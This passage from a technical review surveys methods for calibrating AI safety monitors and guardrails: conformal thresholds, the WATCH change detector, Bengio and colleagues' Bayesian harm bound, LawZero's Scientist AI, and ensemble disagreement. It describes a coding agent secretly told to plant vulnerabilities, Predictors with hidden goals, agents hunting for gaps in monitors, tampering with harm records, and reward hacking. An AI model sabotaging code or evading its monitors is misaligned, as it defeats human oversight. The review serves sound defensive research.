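Adaptive conformal inference adjusted the regions where pedestrians might appear, and an error about someone far away could enlarge these regions until the robot had to stop. The robot sometimes stood still while a pedestrian walked into it. Adjusting the decision instead avoids this, because errors about distant pedestrians cause no loss. The comparison uses a single scene, but it also shows that the guarantee does not protect against a badly chosen step size in the short run.

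*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports a test closer to AI safety, in which a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. The agent had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in about half of its most thorough patches. Ten calls to a weaker model reviewed the patches, and a conformal controller set the weight given to that model's concerns. With targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the system chose a sabotaged patch for 1.3%, 5.0% and 9.7% of the issues.

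At the 5% target, the chosen patches solved 14.3% of the issues, about half the 29.0% solved without oversight. The system solved 12.0% when it always chose the least thorough patch, which was never sabotaged.

The controller could track its targets because Overman and Bayati knew which patches contained a vulnerability and gave it that feedback after every choice. In practice, a developer might learn of a vulnerability months later or never. Overman and Bayati prove that a bounded delay weakens the guarantee only temporarily. Systematic mistakes in the feedback are worse, because if a judge recognises only half of the harmful actions, the controller can meet a 5% target while the true rate is 10%. Overman and Bayati also consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one loss is unacceptable.

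### Labels for one prompt in twenty

A monitor usually gets labels only for the cases it sends to a reviewer. If it sends only suspicious cases, we can't tell from the labels how much harm it lets through. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, solve this problem by randomly choosing which cases to label. In each round, their method either makes a prediction or gets the correct label, so it never gets a label for a case it predicted.

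The method keeps a list of possible thresholds. When it receives a label, it calculates how each threshold would have done on that case, including thresholds it has never used. If it obtains labels in 5% of the rounds, it counts each labelled case twenty times, which makes the estimated totals correct on average. The method then favours thresholds that would have included the correct label in a small prediction set.

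For $T$ rounds, $K$ possible thresholds and a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1, Skalse and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}]\ge\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln K}+1}{T^{1/3}}$$

Coverage is the share of rounds in which the method predicts a set containing the correct label, so a round in which it asks for the label counts as a miss. It asks in a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of rounds.

They tested this on prompts from WildGuardMix. A small language model, trained only on plainly worded prompts, classified each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on plain prompts and 59% on adversarial ones, which disguise harmful requests. With $\beta=0.75$ and 64 thresholds, the prediction sets for adversarial prompts had 72% coverage and contained three of the 14 labels on average. With 8 thresholds, coverage was 78%, but the sets contained almost six labels on average.

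Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, as expected, since it received every label. The difference in size was fairly small given that the new method used labels for only about 5% of the prompts. This is good evidence that a monitor can adapt with far fewer labels.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 6,404 adversarial prompts and the 32 thresholds used in that comparison, the subtracted term is 25 percentage points, so $\beta=0.75$ guarantees only 50% coverage. Reducing the term to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts.

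A set of three labels may also be little help in deciding whether to block a prompt, especially if one of them is "safe". The guarantee limits how often the correct label is missing from the set, but it does not separately limit false alarms or missed harm. It covers any sequence of prompts fixed in advance, however hostile, but not attackers who change their prompts in response to what the monitor does.

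### WATCH: betting that the data have changed

Before changing a threshold, a developer may want to check whether the data have changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) detects changes by betting against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

Each new case receives a conformal p-value, which shows how its score ranks among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets on low p-values multiplies the money by $1.5-p$ after each case. This factor averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If scores start to rise and the next 14 cases all have a p-value of 0.1, the money grows to $1.4^{14}$, or about $111. By Ville's theorem, which also underlies e-valuator, the probability of ever reaching $100 is at most 1% if nothing has changed, so the monitor can raise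 an alarm at $100 however long it runs. In practice, WATCH divides the money between bets on high and low p-values.

Such a test would also raise an alarm over harmless changes, for example if a hospital's patients became slightly younger. WATCH therefore gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. A second test checks only the inputs and triggers this reweighting when they change. If the main test still raises an alarm after that, the inputs have probably changed too much for the reweighting to work. If only the main test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

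Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular data and images, not on language model monitors. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, WATCH detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a method that tracks the error rate directly. The same test without reweighting was about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of reweighting is that it avoids needless alarms. On images, the unweighted test raised an alarm after a slight change in brightness, while WATCH did so only when most of the images were strongly altered.

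Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theorem behind the 1% limit. The corrected version requires that new cases not depend on the order of earlier ones. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, but the condition could fail for a monitor under attack, because an attacker may choose the next prompt based on whether the last one worked.

WATCH's main test needs the true outcome of each case, as adaptive conformal inference does, and only its test on inputs works without labels. By the time WATCH detects a change, the monitor may have handled more than a hundred cases at the wrong error rate. The alarm doesn't change the threshold, so the developer then has to collect new calibration data, including at least 59 independent safe cases for a 5% limit.

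## A Bayesian guardrail that bounds the probability of harm

A conformal threshold requires past cases that resemble the new one, but an agent may propose an action that nobody has tried. Estimating its risk then requires theories about how the world works, and theories that fit the data equally well can give different risk estimates for the new action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a guardrail, a monitor that can block an agent's actions, to handle these differences. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the guardrail is unlikely ever to underestimate the true risk.

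### How an average can hide a warning

A theory, in this setting, assigns a probability to everything the system might observe and to the harm that might follow an action. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data $D$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(\tau\mid D)\propto P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)$$

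Suppose four theories remain, and an agent proposes an action about which they disagree.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm | Share of the posterior so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 60/60 = 100% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 30/90 = 33% |
| C | 8% | 40% | 3.2% | 8/98 = 8.2% |
| D | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 2/100 = 2% |

The usual Bayesian estimate is the average of the harm probabilities, weighted by the posterior. It is the sum of the fourth column, 6.2%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action, although the action is 90% likely to cause harm if theory D is correct.

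For someone who trusts the prior, 6.2% is the right estimate, since harm would follow in about that share of such cases. But the probability of harm could be higher under the correct theory. It can't exceed the highest prediction, 90%, as long as the correct theory is on the list. However, a long list will nearly always contain a theory that predicts disaster, so the guardrail has to drop implausible theories without dropping the correct one.

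### The bound for independent data

In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. If the true theory has a positive prior probability, its posterior approaches 100% as data accumulate. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. In the table this is theory C, so the estimate is 40%.

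Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ for the one the guardrail picks, and $x$ for the proposed action and its context. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number of observations $N$,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\le P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tilde\tau,D)$$

The reason is that once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm.

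Nobody knows when $N$ has been reached, and before then the guardrail can underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 30% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 70% and predicts a 30% chance. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted chance of harm gives 15% for the true theory and 21% for the false one, so the guardrail picks the false theory and reports a risk of 30% when the true risk is 50%.

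### The bound for changing data

An agent that learns also changes its behaviour, and with it the data it collects, so its observations are not independent draws. For this case Bengio and colleagues define a set of plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. For each one it calculates the share in the last column of the table, which is the theory's posterior divided by the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The plausible set contains every theory whose share is at least $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1:

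$$I^\alpha=\Bigl\{\,i_n:\;P(i_n\mid D)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(i_m\mid D)\Bigr\}$$

The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm in this set. With $\alpha=5\%$, the set contains A, B and C, and the estimate is 40%. With $\alpha=1\%$, it also contains D, and the estimate is 90%. But with $\alpha=10\%$, it contains only A and B, and the estimate is 2%, which is less cautious than the ordinary average.

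The guarantee requires $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the bound fails. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following then holds at every step and for every proposed action:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\le\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau_i,D)$$

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior, $1/P(\tau^*\mid D)$, which does not rise on average if the true theory generates the data. Suppose two theories each have a prior of 50%, and the probability of a green light is 80% under the true theory and 40% under the false one. A green light raises the true theory's posterior to 67%, and a red light lowers it to 25%. The inverse therefore goes from 2 to 1.5 with probability 0.8, or to 4 with probability 0.2, and its average is $0.8\times1.5+0.2\times4=2$.

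Ville's theorem, which also underlies e-valuator and WATCH, implies that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, and that product is more than $\alpha$. A theory's share is never smaller than its posterior, so the true theory stays in the set, and the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

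### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a ten-action game known as a bandit problem. Each action has a random selection of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An action's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Episodes last at most 25 steps. The limit is the expected average reward of the best of the ten actions, which is about 4.1. An action with two features that add to the reward therefore causes an explosion about 1.7% of the time, one with three about 13%, and one with four about 45%. The actions with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous, which is meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

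There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible hidden lists. Each is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024, and a computer can update all their probabilities exactly after every reward. The agent tends to choose actions with a high expected reward, and the guardrail forbids any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit $C$. If it forbids all ten actions, the episode ends.

The table shows results over 10,000 episodes at different values of $C$. The "cheating" guardrail has access to the hidden list, which no real guardrail could have.

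| Guardrail | Risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | From the true theory | Almost no explosions at strict limits, many at $C=10\%$ |
| Average | Weighted average over all theories | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits, and usually less reward than with cheating |
| Independent-data rule | From the theory with the highest product | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low $\alpha$ |
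| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Highest in a large set | Rejects almost every action, so few explosions and little reward |
| Plausible set, medium $\alpha$ | Highest in a smaller set | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Highest among very few theories | Rarely rejects anything, so frequent explosions |

The plausible set had no clear advantage over the plain average at the settings that left the agent room to act. The case for using it therefore depends on its guarantee, which holds only for very small values of $\alpha$.

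### The price of the guarantee

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ that small, the plausible set at the start of an episode contains all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature adds reward. The guardrail has to evaluate each action under that theory, so with $C=10\%$ it allows only actions with at most two features. About 1 action in 18 qualifies. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten available actions qualifies, and the game ends before the first move.

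Learning shrinks the set slowly. To tell apart two theories that differ on one feature, the agent has to try actions with that feature, and each try typically multiplies the odds of the true theory over the false one by about 1.6. Reducing the false theory's posterior to 0.00005 of the true one's takes about 20 tries. About half of the actions have any given feature, so an agent choosing at random would need about 40 steps, but an episode has only 25.

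Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that doesn't use a plausible set, but it divides the highest product of posterior and harm by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. In the game this means multiplying the product by 20,480, so the bound would usually be far above 100% and useless.

Outside a game, the true theory's prior could be much smaller. If a theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior of $2^{-100}$, 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below $4\times10^{-32}$, and excluding a theory at that level takes a great deal of evidence. No data can exclude a theory that agrees with the truth about everything observed so far but predicts that the next action will be a disaster. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as their first open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

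A further test measured how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1-1{,}024\,\alpha$, so it guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ reaches 0.001. For larger values of $\alpha$, the measured frequency was much higher than this guaranteed minimum. But when the true risk was 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous actions, where caution matters less.

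### Risk over many steps

A limit on each action is not a limit on the whole task. If every action has a 10% risk, the probability of at least one harm in 25 steps is

$$1-0.9^{25}\approx0.93$$

This is why even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at $C=10\%$, although the riskiest actions it allowed in the game had only two features that gave reward. Their 1.7% risk per step adds up to about 35% over 25 steps. To keep the total risk at 10%, the limit per step would have to be 0.42% for 25 steps and about 0.001% for 10,000 steps.

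The $\delta$ in the guarantee does not grow in this way, because the bound covers all steps together. But the probability of harm at some point is at most $\delta$ plus the accumulated risk of the permitted steps, so a guarantee with $\delta=5\%$ can never certify a total risk below 5%. A developer who wants a total of 1% needs both a stricter limit per step and a smaller $\delta$. The smaller $\delta$ requires a smaller $\alpha$, which makes the guardrail reject even more.

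### What the proof assumes

**The true theory has a positive prior.** Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with the example of a fair coin. In one version, the system considers only two theories, which put the probability of heads at 2/3 and 1/3. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between them. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is normal, and it makes one of the wrong theories about 1,000 times as probable as the other. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If heads means harm, the guardrail will sometimes report a risk of 33% with great confidence when the true risk is 50%.

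*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mainly objects to the bound because checking that the list contains an adequate theory of everything relevant to harm amounts to solving the safety problem itself. This seems right for an agent that can do almost anything, but less so for a narrow system such as the bandit, where one can list every possibility. The objection is also weaker against the estimate than against the proof, because the estimate is high enough whenever some theory in the set predicts at least as much harm as the truth, even if that theory is wrong about other things. But if it is wrong about other things, no theorem ensures that it stays in the set. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

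**The bound assumes that the posterior is correct.** In the game the posterior is exact, but a realistic list of theories is far too long to compute it exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and they note that finding the plausible set is much harder. With an $\alpha$ of 0.00005, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point can remove the true theory from the set. The agent may also learn to find the network's mistakes. If it proposes 1,000 versions of a dangerous action and the network underestimates the risk of 1% of them, ten get through.

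A co-author of the paper agrees, in a post also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, that obtaining the posterior is the hard part, and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power brings estimates of the posterior closer to the true one even without more data, so the guardrail could improve as AI becomes more powerful.

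That depends on the method of approximation. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, cites experiments in which neural networks designed for Bayesian inference broke Bayes' rule, for example by forgetting earlier data. Ordinary language models can't readily replace these networks either, because their probabilities also violate basic rules. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the probabilities that language models gave to a statement and its negation did not add up to 100%.

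**The system records harm correctly.** One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. Their predictions are the same as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data cannot favour the first theory over the second. But their predictions differ for an action that disables the recording. If the first theory predicts certain harm from this action, and the second predicts no risk and is ten times as probable, the average risk weighted by the theories' probabilities is about 9%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action.

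Taking the highest prediction works better here. For a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to be in the plausible set until the recording first fails, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the recording. If an attempt succeeds, the false records count as evidence against the correct theory. Defining harm is another open problem, because someone has to turn a rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

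### LawZero's Scientist AI

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes its immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The planned system, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor, a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that when asked about harm, the Predictor estimates what is true instead of imitating what people would say.

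Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the guardrail for this system. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, $p_r$, with the probability if it withholds the answer, $p_w$:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}-\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}$$

The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. Both probabilities are the Predictor's single best estimates, which average over theories, so this guardrail no longer searches for the most pessimistic plausible theory. Comparing the two probabilities partly compensates for this when the background risk is low. In the example with four theories, the average risk was 6.2%. If the risk without the action is 0.1%, the action multiplies the odds of harm by 66, which is enough to reach most thresholds. If the risk without the action is 5%, the action multiplies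 the odds by only 1.3, and the guardrail could again miss the danger that theory D predicts.

The paper's main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a Predictor with hidden goals, which would understate risks in order to pursue them. It has the form

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both are small because a Predictor pursuing a hidden goal would need to make many separate underestimates of risk that all fit the same plan, and because training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. They say that neither quantity can be calculated in practice, and that experiments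 could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but could not establish it on their own.

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, hostile inputs, human misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. For a guardrail that watches another company's agent, honest mistakes and hostile inputs may well be the main sources of error. Many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so the paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment. But it assumes that a guardrail with the true posterior would meet this limit. One suggestion for future work is a risk budget that each released answer partly uses up.

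LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring advanced AI, but acknowledges that the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The paper lists requirements for the system that prepares the training data, but gives no algorithm. LawZero has published related experiments on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their activations. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often identified the affected sentence with perfect accuracy. LawZero points out that similar disturbances occur in training, so a model might use them to recognise that it is being trained. This possibility is a reason to be careful when testing a Predictor, but the experiments are not evidence about the guardrail.

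*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) addresses another gap: people act on predictions, which can change the outcome. If an oracle gives a start-up a 10% chance of success, investors may stay away and make the forecast come true. A forecast of 90% may also come true. A Predictor that can choose between such forecasts can influence the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would leave the choice to explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, which a mathematical rule fixes in advance. A guardrail could then compare the highest probability in the set with its limit, much as the 2024 proposal uses the most pessimistic plausible theory.

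### Tests and objections from others

The closest experiments so far use ordinary language models to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving these predictions more influence over the agent did not steadily improve safety. Using them to constrain the agent's actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The method could also reduce the number of completed tasks and use much more computation. These guardrails do not compute a posterior over theories, so the result doesn't refute the Bayesian approach, but it suggests that predicting consequences is not enough if the predictions are unreliable.

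A common objection to Scientist AI is that a system can't understand the world without acting in it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that causal knowledge requires intervention, and that a system that can't explore will fall behind those that can. The point about intervention is weaker for a guardrail than for a scientist, because a guardrail can learn from experiments others have run, and LawZero plans to include such data. The point about exploration is more serious, because an agent that explores may understand its own actions better than the monitor does. The monitor's theories will then be least reliable for the most novel plans.

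Other objections concern guarantees in general. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. For policies without such an algorithm, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof does not rule out guarantees like those of Bengio and colleagues, which allow for some probability of error and some needless refusals. It also does not show how common errors are in practice.

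Testing the AI model directly also avoids the question of which theory is correct. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a language model answers a given prompt harmfully. Its algorithm uses the model's internal representations to search first through the continuations most likely to be harmful, which yields useful lower bounds even when harm is extremely rare. A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous for a prompt, but only an upper bound, like the one Bengio and colleagues seek, could justify letting an action go ahead.

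## Ensembles as an approximation to Bayesian uncertainty

For a neural network, every possible setting of the weights is a theory in the sense of Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. The posterior-weighted average risk then becomes an integral over the weights $\theta$, given the training data $D$:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,D)=\int p_\theta(\text{harm}\mid x)\,P(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

A computer could calculate this average exactly for the exploding bandit's 1,024 theories, but not for a guard model, which might have 8 billion weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have about 2.4 billion digits, and evaluating a single setting requires running the network on all its training data. The network also lacks the structure that lets a probabilistic circuit split such a sum into small pieces.

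An ensemble replaces the integral with a plain average over a few trained networks. In a deep ensemble, developers train each network from scratch, with different random starting weights and usually a different order of training examples. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026) point out in *Soft Specialists* that this training does not coordinate the networks to act as samples from a posterior. The share of networks that represent a hypothesis therefore need not match its posterior probability.

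Five networks also take five times as much compute to train as one. Late branching saves part of this compute by training one network most of the way, copying it, and training each copy on the remaining data in a different order.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes even fewer computing resources. It freezes a trained base model and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, or less than 1% as many. A developer can train several adapters on one base model, or fit an approximate posterior over the weights of a single adapter, which is called Bayesian low-rank adaptation. Neither method accounts for uncertainty about the base model's weights.

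Cordero-Encinar and colleagues train the adapters together, so that each example mainly changes the adapters that already fit it best. If training examples contradict each other, different adapters can learn the conflicting answers, whereas a single adapter would have to learn a compromise.

### Uncertainty within members and disagreement between them

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction. For a yes-or-no question it is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. If $S$ members give the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_S$ and their average is $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

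$$H(\bar p)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(p_s)+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first part is the members' average uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each member's prediction and the average prediction. This divergence is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose two groups of five monitors rate the same command:

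| Scores | Average | Total uncertainty | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.469 bits | 0.287 bits | 0.182 bits |
| 0.10 from all five | 0.10 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |

Let allowing a harmful command cost 100 and blocking any command cost 20, so that blocking pays off above a risk of 20%. Someone who trusts the average allows the command in both cases, at an expected cost of 10. (A guardrail that acts on the highest plausible risk would block it in the first case.)

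Suppose all five monitors are equally likely to be right, and a reviewer can find out which one is. With the first group, the reviewer would allow the command if one of the four low scores is right and block it if 0.44 is right. The expected cost falls to $(1+1+2+2+20)/5=5.2$, so the review is worth up to 4.8. With the second group, the risk is 10% whichever monitor is right, so the reviewer would allow the command anyway and the review is worth nothing.

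The value of a review also depends on what it can reveal. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines reducible uncertainty as the amount that a given experiment would remove on average. Finding out which monitor is right removes the 0.182 bits of disagreement. In both cases, a perfect trial run in an isolated copy of the system would remove all 0.469 bits and cut the expected loss from 10 to 2.

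The example assumes that one of the five monitors is right. If the correct risk is 10% but all five report 1%, they are all wrong, yet their disagreement is zero and each estimate has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

### What disagreement reveals as models grow

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of language models' error shows up as disagreement. They studied the prediction of ordinary text, where the log loss of even a perfect predictor is above zero because text is partly random. Write $E$ for that minimum, $\bar L$ for the members' average loss and $L_{\text{ens}}$ for the loss of their pooled prediction. The avoidable loss of an average member is then

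$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{(\bar L-L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}}-E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part is the improvement from pooling. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly pool by averaging the members' log-probabilities and rescaling. With this method, the visible part depends only on how far the predictions differ, so anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answers. The invisible part includes every error that the members share. For the five monitors that report 1% when the risk is 10%, the avoidable loss is 0.21 bits per case, all of it invisible.

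The experiments included 72 comparisons of public models and also used small purpose-built models that predict text one character at a time. In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, ensemble members differ only in their random seed. The Qwen ensembles pair a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, which most of the models can't have seen in training.

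Both parts of the loss shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. The shares in the table are calculated from the fitted curves. The shares for trillion-parameter models are extrapolations, and their ranges cover different assumed values of $E$.

| Family | Fall in invisible loss per tenfold size | Fall in visible loss per tenfold size | Visible share, 1 billion parameters | Visible share, 1 trillion parameters |
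|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 48% | 37% | 12% | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 42% | 31% | 11% | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 45% | 30% | 10% | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen | 47% | 24% | 14% | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 53% | 37% | 10% | 20% (11–25%) |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues emphasise that ensembles reveal a growing share of the uncertainty as models get larger. The size of the share matters more than its growth to someone who relies on disagreement as a warning. At a billion parameters, ensembles miss close to nine tenths of the avoidable loss, and even the most favourable extrapolation has them missing more than half at a trillion. These figures assume an ensemble of unlimited size. By the study's correction, two members reveal about half as much as an unlimited ensemble, and five members about four fifths as much.

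Whether the visible share grows with model size depends on $E$, whose true value is unknown. The best-fitting value was 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the lowest loss of any tested model was 0.334. If $E$ were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, the visible share would shrink with size. Disagreement fell with size regardless of $E$, so a disagreement threshold chosen for small monitors would probably send fewer cases to reviewers if the developer switched to larger ones.

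Disagreement among an ensemble's members helps to locate their errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well it predicts the members' error at individual points in a text, using a stronger model in place of the truth. For the largest ensembles tested in four public model families, disagreement explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in error, compared with 10% to 27% for a single model's entropy. In the character-level models, the single model's entropy was the better predictor.

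An ensemble is also an inefficient way to improve predictions at current model sizes. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew.

### What late branches and adapters lose

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used their character-level models to measure how much disagreement disappears when members share part of their training. If they share the first $b$ units of training data out of $T$, the lost share is approximately

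$$0.857\left(\frac bT\right)^{0.445}$$

Branching two models from a shared training run at the halfway point loses about 63% of the disagreement found between independently trained models, and saves only a quarter of the compute needed to train a pair independently. Branching with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82% of the disagreement.

Pairs of LoRA adapters disagree less than pairs of models with all their weights trained. When the models branched after 62.5% of the training, pairs that continued training all their weights kept about 30% of the disagreement seen between independently trained models. Pairs of LoRA adapters that started from the same point kept roughly 8% to 15%. Other researchers have reported good diversity from LoRA ensembles in classification, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that those ensembles were compared with models that also shared a base.

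Rewarding the members for disagreeing does not solve the problem. In a further experiment, such a reward multiplied the disagreement between late branches by 2.3 to 2.7, but the extra disagreement came mostly from new mistakes. The individual predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit from pooling.

### Monitors with the same data, labels or base model

The same limits should apply to a group of monitors. Five guard models trained on the same labelled conversations can all learn the annotators' mistakes. If the annotators marked a certain kind of fraud as safe, all five may assign it a risk of 1%, and five more guards trained on those labels would probably give similar estimates. Five activation probes on one model may give different estimates from the same activations, but none of them can detect a danger that leaves no trace there. *Evaluator Ensembles Under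 Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a misleading feature that affects all the evaluators shifts their average score without making their scores diverge.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) provides some direct evidence of this in monitors. Three released prompt-injection detectors from two vendors missed the same kind of attack and were almost certain that it was harmless.

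Correlated errors also limit what an average can gain. If the errors of $S$ monitors are equally large and each pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{S}{1+(S-1)\rho}$$

independent monitors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models that were making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.7. The correlation between safety monitors could be quite different, but the formula shows how quickly extra members lose their value.

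Buying monitors from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, which is a reason to use a variety of models. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language models used as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one.

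*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This need not conflict with the growing visible share in the scaling study, because the paper compares different models' mistakes on benchmark questions, while the visible share measures how much of the loss in predicting text disappears when similar models pool their predictions.

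Some shared errors can be detected without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts contradictions that several models have in common, such as accepting both a statement and its negation. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the count gives a lower bound on shared error. But models that are consistently wrong in the same way produce no contradictions, and detecting their errors requires cases with independently checked labels.

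### Tests on reward models

Tests of whether ensembles or Bayesian layers improve the calibration of guard models or activation probes are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and whose scores developers use to train it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods:

- 20 small networks that read the output of one shared language model
- 8 LoRA adapters on a shared base model
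- 20 versions of one model, each with a random selection of its internal values switched off
- a Bayesian posterior over the weights of the final layer only

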